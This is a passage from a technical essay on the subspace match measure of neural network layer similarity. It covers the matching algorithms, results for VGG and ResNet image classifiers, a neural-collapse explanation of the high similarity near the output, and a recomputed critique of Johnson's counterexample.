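Suppose the neurons in A have activation vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, and those in B have e₁, e₂ + e₃ and e₄, where eᵢ is 1 on input i and 0 on every other input. If the tolerance is 0.5, Algorithm 1 runs as follows.

| Step | Test | Deleted | Remaining in A | Remaining in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | e₁, e₂, e₃ | e₁, e₂ + e₃, e₄ |
| Round 1 | A against B | e₂, e₃ | e₁ | e₁, e₂ + e₃, e₄ |
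| Round 1 | B against A | e₂ + e₃, e₄ | e₁ | e₁ |
| Round 2 | both | none | e₁ | e₁ |

The closest vector to e₂ in B's span is (e₂ + e₃)/2, at a distance of 0.707, so e₂ fails, and e₃ fails for the same reason. Once both are removed, B's neuron e₂ + e₃ is at right angles to everything left in A, so it fails too. Only e₁ remains on each side, and the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33.

Yet e₂ + e₃ lies in the span of A's original layer. Each layer's span is three-dimensional, and the two spans share the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂ + e₃. A neuron in A's next layer could receive the signal e₂ + e₃ by giving equal weights to A's second and third neurons. Subspace match discards this shared direction because neither of those neurons can be reproduced on its own from B's layer. The order of testing can't affect the result, because the maximum match is unique. If B is tested first, e₂ + e₃ passes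 at first, but A's second and third neurons then fail, so e₂ + e₃ fails in the next round.

The score can be zero even when the layers share a direction. Let A have neurons e₁ and e₂, and let B have e₁ + e₂ + e₃ and e₃. The sum of A's neurons equals the difference of B's, so both next layers could receive the signal e₁ + e₂. But each of A's neurons is at a distance of 0.707 from B's span, so at a tolerance of 0.5 the algorithm deletes both in the first step and then deletes both of B's. A conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues raised this possibility, describing a weighted sum of all the neurons in one layer that equals a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other, with no smaller groups matching. The reviewer thought it reasonable to say that such sums compute the same representation, even though the method might not detect it. The score thus depends on how a layer distributes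 its signals among its neurons, as well as on the signals themselves.

### Finding simple matches

Algorithm 2 finds one minimal match for a chosen neuron v. It first runs Algorithm 1, and reports failure if v is not in the maximum match. Otherwise it removes the neurons in the match one at a time, running Algorithm 1 on the remaining neurons after each removal. If v is still in the resulting match, the algorithm continues with that smaller match. If not, it goes back to the previous match before trying the next neuron.

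The algorithm needs to try removing each neuron only once. If removing u eliminates v, then no match within the current set of neurons contains v without u, and neither does any match within the smaller sets that come later. The algorithm therefore calls Algorithm 1 at most once per neuron, plus once at the start, and its running time is polynomial (it grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data).

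In the example with four pairs of neurons, let v be x₁. If the algorithm tries removing x₂ first, y₂ drops out too, but x₁ remains, along with pairs 3 and 4. Removing x₃ then leaves pairs 1 and 4. Removing x₄ would leave only pair 1, which doesn't match on its own, so the algorithm restores pair 4 and returns pairs 1 and 4. If it had tried x₄ and x₃ first, it would have returned pairs 1 and 2.

Algorithm 2 can fail without the test missing from Algorithm 1's pseudocode. After Algorithm 2 removes a neuron from A, the rest of A's neurons still pass, because B's group hasn't changed. Algorithm 1 as printed would then stop without testing B. If v is in B, Algorithm 2 would remove all of A's neurons and return a group that isn't a match.

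Algorithm 3 lists all the minimal matches of v. It deletes one neuron from each match found so far and runs Algorithm 2 on the remaining neurons, trying every combination of such deletions until it finds a new match or runs out of combinations. This procedure can't miss a minimal match of v. An unlisted minimal match can't contain a listed one, so each listed match has at least one neuron outside the unlisted match. Deleting one such neuron from each listed match leaves the unlisted match intact, and Algorithm 2 then returns a match that is not yet on the list.

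If v has five minimal matches of 20 neurons each, trying all the combinations to confirm that there isn't a sixth takes up to 20⁵ = 3.2 million runs of Algorithm 2. Wang and colleagues give the running time as L^O(N_v), where L is the number of neurons in both layers times the number of inputs, and N_v is the number of minimal matches of v. The time is polynomial when each neuron has at most one minimal match, as under the two conditions above.

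To find all the simple matches, we have to run Algorithm 3 for the neurons in both networks. Suppose A has two neurons at right angles, and B has exact copies of both, plus a third neuron at a relative distance of exactly ε from their plane. Each neuron in A matches its own copy, so a search that starts from A's neurons finds only those two pairs. B's third neuron belongs to a simple match containing all five neurons, which we find only by starting a search from that third neuron.

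In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced Algorithm 3 with a random sample. They ran Algorithm 2 several times for every neuron, removing neurons in random order, and collected the distinct matches. Every match found this way is a simple match, but the sample can be a tiny fraction of the total, and some matches are more likely to appear than others, probably the small ones. Suppose a neuron v has exactly two minimal matches, one with a single partner and the other with 39 different partners. The search misses the smaller match only if it removes the single partner before any of the other 39, which happens one time in 40. So the sampling method is unlikely to be the reason if a sample contains few small simple matches.

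A more recent method, from *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026), also allows neurons to remain unmatched, but it pairs individual neurons instead of comparing spans. It matches a chosen fraction of each layer, minimizing the total mismatch between paired neurons.

### What the sizes of simple matches were meant to reveal

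Wang and colleagues considered the simple match the most important concept in their theory. Many simple matches with one neuron from each network would mean that the networks had learned very similar representations neuron by neuron. If all the simple matches were large, it would be reasonable to say that the networks had learned different representations, "at least in details". A similarity of 1 is compatible with either result, because two layers of 512 neurons could consist of 512 one-to-one matches or of a single simple match containing all 1,024 neurons.

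The sizes also bear on an older debate about whether networks represent a feature with a single neuron (a local code) or spread it over many (a distributed code). Li and colleagues had reasoned that comparing networks trained from different seeds could help settle this. A neuron that reappears on its own in another network suggests a local code. If predicting it takes a few of the other network's neurons, the code is slightly distributed. They would have called the code fully distributed if predictions had required a dense mixture of the whole layer. They concluded that the first two layers of their networks mixed local and slightly distributed codes. The sizes of simple matches would give a numerical measure of how distributed a code is.

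This reading is limited because the size of a large simple match doesn't show that all its neurons work as a unit. The match may contain smaller ones, as in the example with x₂ = (0, 1) and y₂ = (1, 1). A neuron that always outputs zero is also a simple match, of size one. The size of a match also depends on the tolerance, as in the four-input example.

A match also doesn't show what its neurons respond to. The same reviewer asked what very small simple matches represent, and suggested sorting images along the direction in which a match's neurons vary most. Wang and colleagues' supplement instead shows two simple matches from fully connected layers, with the nine images that most strongly activate each neuron. The reviewer found these pictures compelling and raised the paper's score. But two selected examples can't establish that small simple matches generally correspond to recognisable features.

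## What the measure reported for image classifiers, and why the two ends agree

Wang and colleagues applied their algorithms to two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, followed by fully connected layers. ResNet has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The number in a network's name gives its layer count. They trained five of these networks on CIFAR-10 and also trained VGG16 on ImageNet.

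For each setting they used five seeds, which gives ten pairs of networks. They compared corresponding layers on validation images and averaged the similarity over the pairs. The scores varied little from pair to pair. Unless otherwise noted, they took each neuron's output after ReLU.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Validation accuracy | Smallest share of images that two such networks both get right |
|---|---|---|
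| VGG11 | 91.10% | 82.20% |
| VGG13 | 92.78% | 85.56% |
| VGG16 | 92.84% | 85.68% |
| ResNet18 | 94.24% | 88.48% |
| ResNet34 | 95.33% | 90.66% |

The last column follows from the accuracies. If two VGG16 networks each misclassify 7.16% of the images, their errors together cover at most 14.32%, so both are right on at least 85.68%.

### Low similarity at most layers

The maximum matching similarity was very low at most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. Wang and colleagues found this surprising because of the common belief that convolutional layers learn to extract specific patterns. They concluded that networks with the same architecture may learn different intermediate patterns.

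The similarity was higher at the two ends. Layers close to the input were relatively similar in all the networks. Layers close to the output were sometimes very similar, but not in VGG16 on ImageNet. VGG11 and VGG13 gave similar results to the other CIFAR-10 networks, and Wang and colleagues suggested that their conclusions might apply to most modern deep networks. That suggestion goes far beyond the two families of convolutional classifiers and two photograph datasets they tested.

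They also sampled simple matches at one layer near each end. Near the input, at a tolerance of 0.3, the maximum match contained 44 neurons from one network, and the simple matches had up to roughly 40 neurons. Near the output, at a tolerance of 0.152, the maximum match contained 118 neurons from one network, and the simple matches had roughly 85 to 110. They don't state whether the simple-match sizes count neurons in one network or both. Small simple matches were rare at both layers, so even where the layers were similar overall, the similarity did not come from single neurons or small groups.

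The supplement also compares untrained networks. Two untrained networks with different random weights were similar to some extent, so a moderate score for trained networks is not by itself evidence of shared learning. A network before training and the same network after training were much less similar than the two untrained networks were, which shows that the measure doesn't give a high score to every pair of networks that share an architecture and receive the same images.

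Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity of untrained networks to their weights coming from the same random distribution, but this is only part of the explanation. With 10,000 inputs, two independent sets of 512 random vectors would normally span very different subspaces, even if they came from the same distribution. The subspaces are close only if the distribution is concentrated along a few directions, which can happen when the inputs vary along only a few directions or when ReLU gives all the neurons a large positive mean.

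### The reviewers' doubts

The three conference reviewers of the paper by Wang and colleagues liked the theory more than the experiments. At the time of review, the main text covered only VGG networks on CIFAR-10. One reviewer thought some readers could find the results unconvincing and asked for more architectures and tasks. Another wanted an experiment to test whether the measure gave the expected results in transfer learning, where a network trained for one task continues training on a similar one.

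The third reviewer asked for a "null hypothesis", such as a comparison between a trained and an untrained network, because some matches might arise from chance correlations. The reviewer also asked how large the maximum match had to be for two layers to count as similar. The submission described the lower layers as dissimilar because they reached high similarity only at a tolerance of 0.5, and the reviewer called this "a bit heuristic".

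The published paper meets some of these requests. It includes ResNets and ImageNet, and its supplement includes the comparisons with untrained networks. The reviewer who had asked for more architectures then recommended acceptance. However, Wang and colleagues still don't set a threshold for calling two layers similar, and they don't subtract the similarity of untrained networks from the scores of trained ones. In the main text, they use the comparison between a trained and an untrained network only to support their explanation of why networks agree at the output end.

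### Later uses of the measure

In 2019, Akhila Ranga and three other students at the University of Virginia repeated part of Wang and colleagues' work as a course project. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with two seeds and compared the networks on 500 images. They reported an average similarity of 3.19% for simple matches at the last layer, and took this to confirm the original result.

This is weak support. The later layers of VGG16 have 512 neurons, so with only 500 inputs, two layers can match just because both sets of activation vectors fill the whole space. The 3.19% is also hard to interpret. If a typical simple match contains 3.19% of the neurons, then simple matches are small, which would point towards neuron-level similarity. The figure supports the original result only if most of the neurons had no match and counted as zeros in the average.

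No one appears to have published subspace match scores for transformers, the architecture of current language models, although Klabunde and colleagues include the measure in their survey. Researchers have used other methods to compare neurons across transformers. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) measures the correlation between pairs of neurons over the same image or text positions.

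*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses a similarly named "subspace matching score" for transformers, but it is a different measure. It is the largest cosine between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other, so it equals 1 whenever the two subspaces share a direction, even if they differ in all the others. Maximum matching similarity can be 0 in the same situation. The low scores reported in 2018 therefore remain a finding about convolutional image classifiers.

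### The input end: 27 weights per filter

Wang and colleagues say the layers near the input are similar because both networks receive the same images and because a filter in an early layer has few weights, so its outputs lie in a low-dimensional space. We can check this for the first layer by counting.

A 3 × 3 filter on three colour channels has 27 weights. As the filter moves across the images, each of the 27 pixel values under it forms a vector with one entry per sampled position. Before ReLU, the filter's activation vector is a weighted sum of these 27 vectors, plus a multiple of the constant vector if the filter has a bias. The pixel vectors are the same for every network, so the activation vectors of all first-layer filters lie in the same space, which has 27 dimensions, or 28 with biases.

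VGG has 64 filters in its first layer. If chosen at random, they almost certainly span the whole space. Trained filters also span it unless training leaves too few of them independent. When the first layers of two networks both span the whole space, they have the same span, so their maximum matching similarity is 1 even at a tolerance of zero. This holds whether both networks are trained, both are untrained, or only one is trained.

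Two layers can be similar overall without having small simple matches. Ten random filters from one network span a ten-dimensional subspace, and ten from the other almost certainly span a different one. The spans become equal only when each group fills the whole 27-dimensional space, so if there are no biases, every simple exact match contains 27 neurons from each network.

The argument applies only to the first layer. In VGG13 and VGG16, the second layer also has 64 neurons, but each has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The layer's 64 activation vectors span at most 64 dimensions of a space that may have 576, and that space depends on what the first layer computes, so the two networks' spans need not coincide.

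Even in the first layer, ReLU bends each neuron's response at a different place, so the outputs no longer lie in the 28-dimensional space. To estimate how far outside it they lie, suppose that a neuron's total before ReLU, t, follows a bell curve centred on zero. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2. The part t/2 is still a weighted sum of pixels, and it accounts for half the squared length of the neuron's activation vector. The average of |t|/2, a constant, accounts for another 32%. The remaining 18% lies outside the space, which puts the neuron at a distance of about 0.43 of its length.

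So weighted sums of pixels and a constant can reproduce such a neuron at a tolerance of 0.5, but not at 0.3. The other network's neurons can't reproduce these sums exactly, because they have passed through ReLU too. But there are 64 of them for 28 dimensions, and neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so most of the variation lies in a few of those dimensions. Many first-layer neurons could plausibly match at 0.5 for this reason alone.

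Of the 44 neurons that matched near the input at a tolerance of 0.3, some may have matched because their totals are mostly positive and ReLU leaves them almost unchanged. Others may have matched because they detect features that both networks learned. Li and colleagues had found one-to-one partners for most first-layer neurons in their networks, although by a much looser standard.

Comparing a trained first layer with an untrained one, before and after ReLU, would help separate these explanations. The similarity should be 1 before ReLU. If it fell much further after ReLU than it does for two trained networks, this would suggest that training gives the first layers something in common beyond the 28 dimensions.

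### The output end: ten shared directions

Wang and colleagues argue that two accurate networks must have well-aligned outputs, and that the layers just before the output must therefore be similar too, because a linear transformation could not turn dissimilar layers into similar outputs.

The first step is only roughly true. Accuracy depends on which category gets the highest score, and two networks can agree on that while giving quite different scores. But suppose that the scores are identical on all d validation images. Let H_A be the table whose columns are the activation vectors of A's last hidden layer, and let W_A hold the weights that turn them into scores, with the same notation for B. Leaving out biases, the table of scores is

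O = H_A W_A = H_B W_B.

Each column of O contains one category's scores for all the images. This column is a weighted sum of A's activation vectors by the first equation, and of B's by the second. Every column of O therefore lies in both spans, so identical outputs force the two layers to share some directions.

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so O has ten columns, and the outputs force the two layers to share at most ten directions. If each layer has 512 neurons with independent activation vectors, the other 502 directions can differ completely.

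Ten shared directions also don't guarantee any matches. Suppose the remaining 502 directions in A are at right angles to B's span, and a neuron's activation vector is spread evenly over all 512 directions in its layer. Only 10/512, or about 2%, of its squared length lies in B's span. Its distance from that span is 0.99 of its length, so it has no match at any tolerance the experiments used. If all the neurons are like this, the similarity is 0 even though the outputs are identical. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) also gives an example of two networks with identical outputs and no match at the hidden layer.

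The second step of the argument does hold when there are enough categories. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) derives conditions under which networks with equal output probabilities must have hidden representations that differ only by an invertible linear transformation. In the version given by *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), a last hidden layer with M dimensions needs at least M + 1 categories with sufficiently varied weights, because M independent differences between scores determine the M hidden values. As *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes, a classifier trained perfectly on unlimited data would therefore have the same last hidden layer every time, up to a linear transformation.

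Identical outputs could force two networks to share every direction in a 512-neuron layer only if there were at least 513 categories. CIFAR-10 has ten, so they could force at most about 2% of the directions to be shared. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and the last hidden layer of the standard VGG16 has 4,096 neurons, so the limit for that layer is about a quarter. If shared outputs were the main cause of similarity near the output, the ImageNet network should have been more likely to show it, but it showed none there. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's relatively low accuracy, which would make the outputs agree less. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the high scores on CIFAR-10.

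### Late layers that shrink towards one point per class

Something has to remove most of the 502 directions that the outputs leave free. A likely candidate is neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described two years after the subspace match experiments. They trained VGG, ResNet and a third architecture, DenseNet, on seven image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and continued long after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly. During this last phase, four things happened:

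- Training images of the same class produced almost the same outputs in the last hidden layer.
- The average outputs of the classes, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles from one another.
- The weights for each class's score lined up with that class's average.
- The network increasingly just chose the class with the nearest average.

The first of these matters most for subspace match. If every image of a class produces the same outputs, a neuron's activation vector depends only on the classes of the images. Take six images, two from each of three classes, and suppose that the neurons have these outputs:

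| Neuron | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| y₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The neurons of network A (x₁ to x₃) span the set of all vectors with equal entries within each class, and so do the neurons of network B (y₁ to y₃). All six neurons therefore form an exact match, even though no neuron in A is a multiple of a neuron in B. If we added hundreds of neurons to both networks, they would all match too, as long as their outputs depended only on the class.

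With ten classes, all the activation vectors in both layers lie in the same ten-dimensional space, and each layer generally spans all of it, so the similarity is 1. Collapse raises the score by eliminating the directions the two layers don't share, without increasing the number they do share, which stays at ten or fewer.

This link between neural collapse and subspace match is an inference. Papyan and colleagues did not compare networks in this way, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much their networks had collapsed or report whether training continued past zero training error.

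Collapse would not have to be complete for a neuron to pass. If the other network reproduces everything about a neuron's activations except how they differ between images of the same class, the neuron passes at a tolerance of 0.5 as long as these differences make up at most 25% of the squared length of its activation vector. At a tolerance of 0.152, the limit is 2.3%.

Simple models suggest why training would remove the free directions. *Position* (2025) gives an informal derivation for a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU. If the starting weights are small, training keeps the two weight matrices balanced, so they end up with the same number of independent directions. The second matrix needs only as many independent directions as there are classes, so the first has no more than that. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves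 that differences within classes vanish in networks that end with at least two linear layers, if the training error is low and those layers are approximately balanced.

Balance comes from how we train the network. The task alone doesn't require it, because linear networks with different hidden representations can compute the same function, as Braun and colleagues showed. Two networks can therefore reach the same outputs with or without collapse, but their last hidden layers would score as similar on subspace match only with collapse.

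### Validation images and earlier layers

However, Wang and colleagues used validation images, and collapse occurs mainly in the training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tracked the variation within classes, divided by the variation between classes, on training and test images. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio appeared to approach zero on the training images but not on the test images. The ratio did not become negligible on the test images for any network or dataset they tried, and for VGG on CIFAR-10 it did not become negligible on the training images either.

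They also tested for a weaker form of collapse, in which every new image lands on one of the ten class points but may land on the wrong one. This didn't happen either, but it is a useful limiting case because we can calculate the subspace match it would produce. Suppose a neuron in A responds to only one class. Its activation vector is then nonzero only for the images that A assigns to that class, and the corresponding direction in B is nonzero only for the images that B assigns to it. If the classes are equally large and the networks assign a share a of the images to the same class, the neuron's distance from B's span is about √(1 − a²) of its length.

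| Share of images assigned to the same class | Distance as a fraction of length |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 87% | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.71 |

Two ResNet34 networks agree on at least 90.66% of the CIFAR-10 validation images, so a neuron of this kind would match at a tolerance of 0.5. For it to match at 0.3, the networks would have to agree on more than 95% of the images. At 70% agreement, it would not match at either tolerance. Low accuracy could therefore remove the similarity near the output, as Wang and colleagues proposed for VGG16 on ImageNet. Neurons that respond to many classes are less sensitive to disagreement, because the two networks share the constant part of their output.

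The simple matches that Wang and colleagues found near the output had roughly 85 to 110 neurons. They don't name the network, but it was probably trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, since the ImageNet network had no similarity near the output. If differences within classes were negligible, ten well-chosen neurons from each network would span the ten class directions, and simple matches would contain at most about ten neurons from each. Differences within classes must then have been large enough to matter at a tolerance of 0.152. A match may then need many more neurons, because the neurons' within-class differences partly cancel in a weighted sum.

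The measurements therefore fit partial collapse much better than complete collapse. Wang and colleagues took the lack of small simple matches near the output as evidence that the similarity came from alignment with the output and was not intrinsic to the representations. Partial collapse would explain how this alignment makes the layers similar, since both would mostly encode the class.

The two sets of measurements differ in another way for ResNets. The last hidden layer that Papyan and colleagues studied averages each channel over all positions in the image, whereas Wang and colleagues sampled individual positions. A channel's average can be the same for every image of a dog even if its outputs at individual positions vary with where the dog is. In that case, if the averages collapsed, the convolutional layer's score would rise less than the score of the averages.

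The similarity near the output also extended over more than one layer, so collapse would have to reach back beyond the last layer to explain it. Hui and colleagues found some evidence that it does, though they called the result preliminary. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the second later and less, and the first least.

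More recent papers report the same trend. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them decreased from layer to layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) studied networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each and found that this ratio fell with depth, and at every layer during training, at least on the training images. Such a gradual decrease would make the similarity rise towards the output and leave the middle layers with many directions that the two networks need not share.

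Even strongly collapsed layers keep some detail within classes. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) examined a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into five, and found finer clusters within the merged classes in the last hidden layer. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, another measure of variability within classes rose as the usual ratio fell. Such detail has little effect on subspace match when it is small compared with the differences between classes, so two late layers can score high even if they arrange the images within each class differently.

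One could test the collapse explanation directly by computing the similarity separately on training and validation images, repeatedly, as training continues past zero training error. If the explanation is right, the score near the output should keep rising on the training images and rise less on the validation images.

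## Identical outputs with unmatched hidden layers

Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks or the measure caused the low scores. In a short note from January 2019, Johnson argued that the measure was probably the cause.

Johnson claims that networks can produce identical outputs even though their hidden layers don't match, and that spans that don't match may still be isomorphic, meaning that a reversible linear map carries one onto the other. Johnson thinks we should treat representations as identical when their spans are isomorphic.

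### Factoring a function through a hidden layer

We can split a network at a hidden layer into two functions. The first, g, turns an input into the hidden layer's outputs, and the second, h, turns those into the network's output. The network computes f(x) = h(g(x)), so f factors through the hidden layer. The same f can usually factor in several ways. For example, we can compute 6x by doubling x and then tripling the result, or by tripling first. Johnson infers that two networks can match exactly at the output without matching at all at a hidden layer.

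This doesn't follow from factoring alone, because hidden layers that compute different functions can still match. In the example of 6x, the hidden neuron outputs 2x in one network and 3x in the other, so the two activation vectors are multiples of each other and match exactly. Swapping two neurons, or reversibly mixing the whole layer in any other way, also changes g without affecting the match.

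Two hidden layers are mismatched only if their neurons' activations have different spans. When two networks with one hidden layer have identical outputs, both spans contain the directions that make up the output, so the spans can differ only in directions that the output doesn't use. Johnson's argument therefore depends on an example with such a difference.

### Johnson's example, recomputed

Johnson's two networks each have two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two output neurons and no biases. We feed them the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With the printed weights, the hidden neurons behave as follows.

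| Hidden neuron | Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| A, second | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B, first | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |

In both networks, each output neuron subtracts the second hidden neuron's activation from the first's. Network A outputs 0 on both inputs, as Johnson states, but network B outputs 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so the two networks' outputs are not identical.

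The hidden layers also partly match. A's two neurons and B's first neuron all have the activation vector (1, 0), and only B's second neuron, with (0, 1), has no match. The maximum matching similarity is therefore 3/4 at every tolerance, not 0. A's span is a line and B's is a plane, so the spans aren't isomorphic, and the example supports neither claim.

Johnson lists the activation vectors as (1, 1) for both of A's neurons and (1, 0) for both of B's. But A's neurons can't have the activation vector (1, 1). If a neuron without a bias has a positive weighted sum on the input (1, 1), it has a negative one on (−1, −1), which ReLU turns into 0. The printed vectors equal the two layers' outputs on the input (1, 1), so Johnson may have listed all the neurons' outputs for one input instead of one neuron's outputs for all inputs.

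Changing one weight, so that B's first neuron has weights (−1, 0), fixes the example. Both of B's neurons then have the activation vector (0, 1). Both networks output 0 on both inputs, both spans are lines, and the similarity is 0. But each of B's neurons outputs 1 minus what A's neurons output, so the mismatch comes only from the missing bias, and centring the activation vectors gives an exact match.

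### Two networks that add three numbers

A better example uses three inputs, e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1). Each network has two hidden ReLU neurons without biases and one output neuron that adds their activations. On these inputs, a hidden neuron's activation vector equals its list of weights.

| Hidden neuron | Weights and activation vector | Closest vector in the other network's span | Distance as a fraction of length |
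|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 0) | (½, 0, ½) | 0.707 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1) | (½, 1, ½) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 1, 0) | (0, ½, ½) | 0.707 |
| B, second | (1, 0, 1) | (1, ½, ½) | 0.5 |

Both networks output (1, 1, 1). At a tolerance below 0.5, none of the neurons passes the test, so the maximum match is empty. From 0.5 up to 0.707, A's second neuron initially passes, but the algorithm deletes A's first neuron because it fails. Measured against A's second neuron alone, B's neurons are at distances of 0.707 and 0.866, so the algorithm deletes both. This leaves nothing to match A's second neuron, so the maximum match is again empty. At a tolerance of 0.707 or more, all four neurons pass and the similarity is 1.

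The outputs also agree beyond these three inputs, because both networks output the sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ whenever all three numbers are non-negative. Network A computes it as x₁ + (x₂ + x₃) and network B as x₂ + (x₁ + x₃).

The hidden layers do differ, because each loses a distinction that the other keeps. A's hidden layer gives the same outputs for e₂ and e₃, while B's gives the same outputs for e₁ and e₃. Centring the activation vectors raises every distance to 0.87.

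The size of the mismatch depends on the inputs. With many random inputs whose three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest relative distance falls to about 0.35, so the layers match completely at a tolerance of 0.5. The distance falls because all the activation vectors now share a large positive mean. If we centre them, the largest distance is 0.707 again.

So Johnson's claim about outputs is correct, even though the printed example doesn't establish it. The claim isn't a reason to think subspace match unsuitable, though Johnson treats it as one. The two hidden layers in this example keep different information, so a measure of hidden layers should give them a low score.

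*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other contains. They are representationally similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer the input determines. But two representations can be functionally similar for a task without being representationally similar, because the networks can discard different details that the task doesn't need. A low subspace match between networks with equal outputs would therefore be a fault in the measure only if we wanted it to measure what the networks do.

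### From hand-picked weights to trained networks

An example with hand-picked weights shows only that such pairs exist. Johnson suggests that training from different starting weights could also produce them, but offers no experiment.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* provides some evidence that networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar hidden layers. Its ResNet18 classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, had a last hidden layer of only two dimensions, so each class formed a visible cluster in a plane. In one network the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had similar test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their last hidden layers was only 0.55.

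The paper also proves that hidden layers can be far from linearly related even when the output probabilities are almost equal. The construction rearranges the clusters and then enlarges the weights that produce the class scores. In a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean correlation between the hidden layers never rose above 0.001. This works because a confident classifier gives almost no probability to any class but one, so rearranging the other classes changes only those tiny probabilities.

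*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones to develop further. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same architecture, by gradient descent from random weights until its picture was effectively identical.

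The inputs here are pixel positions, so a neuron's activation vector is a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found no symmetry until the output layer. Any weighted sum of symmetric pictures is symmetric, so symmetric neurons can't reproduce an asymmetric picture. But Kumar and colleagues didn't compute subspace match, and they compared two methods of finding a network rather than two random seeds.

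Requiring the outputs to agree on every possible input, not just on a sample, also limits how far the hidden layers can differ. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) studies fully connected networks in which the only ways to change the weights without changing the function are to reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors. If two networks of this kind compute the same function, their neurons correspond one to one and the similarity is 1 at every hidden layer.

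Grigsby and colleagues prove that a sizeable set of weights has this property in any architecture whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In their experiments with random weights, networks with this property seemed to become rarer with depth and more common as the width and the number of inputs grew together. Some of the exceptions would not affect subspace match. For example, if two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, we can slightly change the weight between them without changing any neuron's output.

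This limit doesn't apply to the two networks that add three numbers, because they differ on negative inputs. For example, on (0, 1, −1), A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. Classifiers trained from different seeds are further from the theorem's assumption, since they disagree even on some of the validation images.

### Why isomorphic spans need not be similar

Johnson's other claim is much weaker. Two finite-dimensional spans are isomorphic whenever they have the same dimension. If we count isomorphic spans as the same representation, we are comparing only the number of independent neurons.

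Suppose a layer in an image classifier has 512 neurons with linearly independent activation vectors over 10,000 images. Its span is isomorphic to the span of any other 512 linearly independent vectors, including vectors from an untrained network, a network trained for an unrelated task, or a random number generator. We therefore can't use isomorphism to determine whether two networks learned the same thing.

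Johnson is right that isomorphic spaces have the same algebraic structure, but that structure consists only of adding vectors and multiplying them by numbers. It doesn't include which entry of an activation vector belongs to which image, and without knowing that we can't say what a neuron responds to.

A more useful criterion is that the map must carry network A's hidden outputs for each image to network B's hidden outputs for the same image. Let H_A and H_B be the tables whose columns are the two layers' activation vectors, so that each row contains a layer's outputs for one image. A linear map from A to B that respects the images is then a table of weights M for which

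H_B = H_A M.

This equation means that every activation vector in B is a weighted sum of those in A, so B's span lies inside A's. If the map is reversible, A's span also lies inside B's, and the spans are equal. Conversely, if the spans are equal, we can write each layer's activation vectors as weighted sums of the other's, which gives a map in each direction. An isomorphism that respects the images therefore exists if and only if the two whole layers form an exact match.

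The theorem about equal output probabilities in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also gives a map of this kind, because it relates the two hidden layers input by input.

Almudévar and Ortega argue that similarity depends on which maps we allow, so representations that look different under a restricted set of maps may be equivalent under a larger one. For instance, the repaired version of Johnson's example fails to match under linear maps but matches once we allow constant shifts. The two networks that add three numbers don't match under any map. B's hidden outputs are the same for e₁ and e₃, but A's are different, so no function of B's outputs can recover A's. Yet both spans are planes, so these representations would count as identical under Johnson's criterion.

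### When noise in the weights removes the difference

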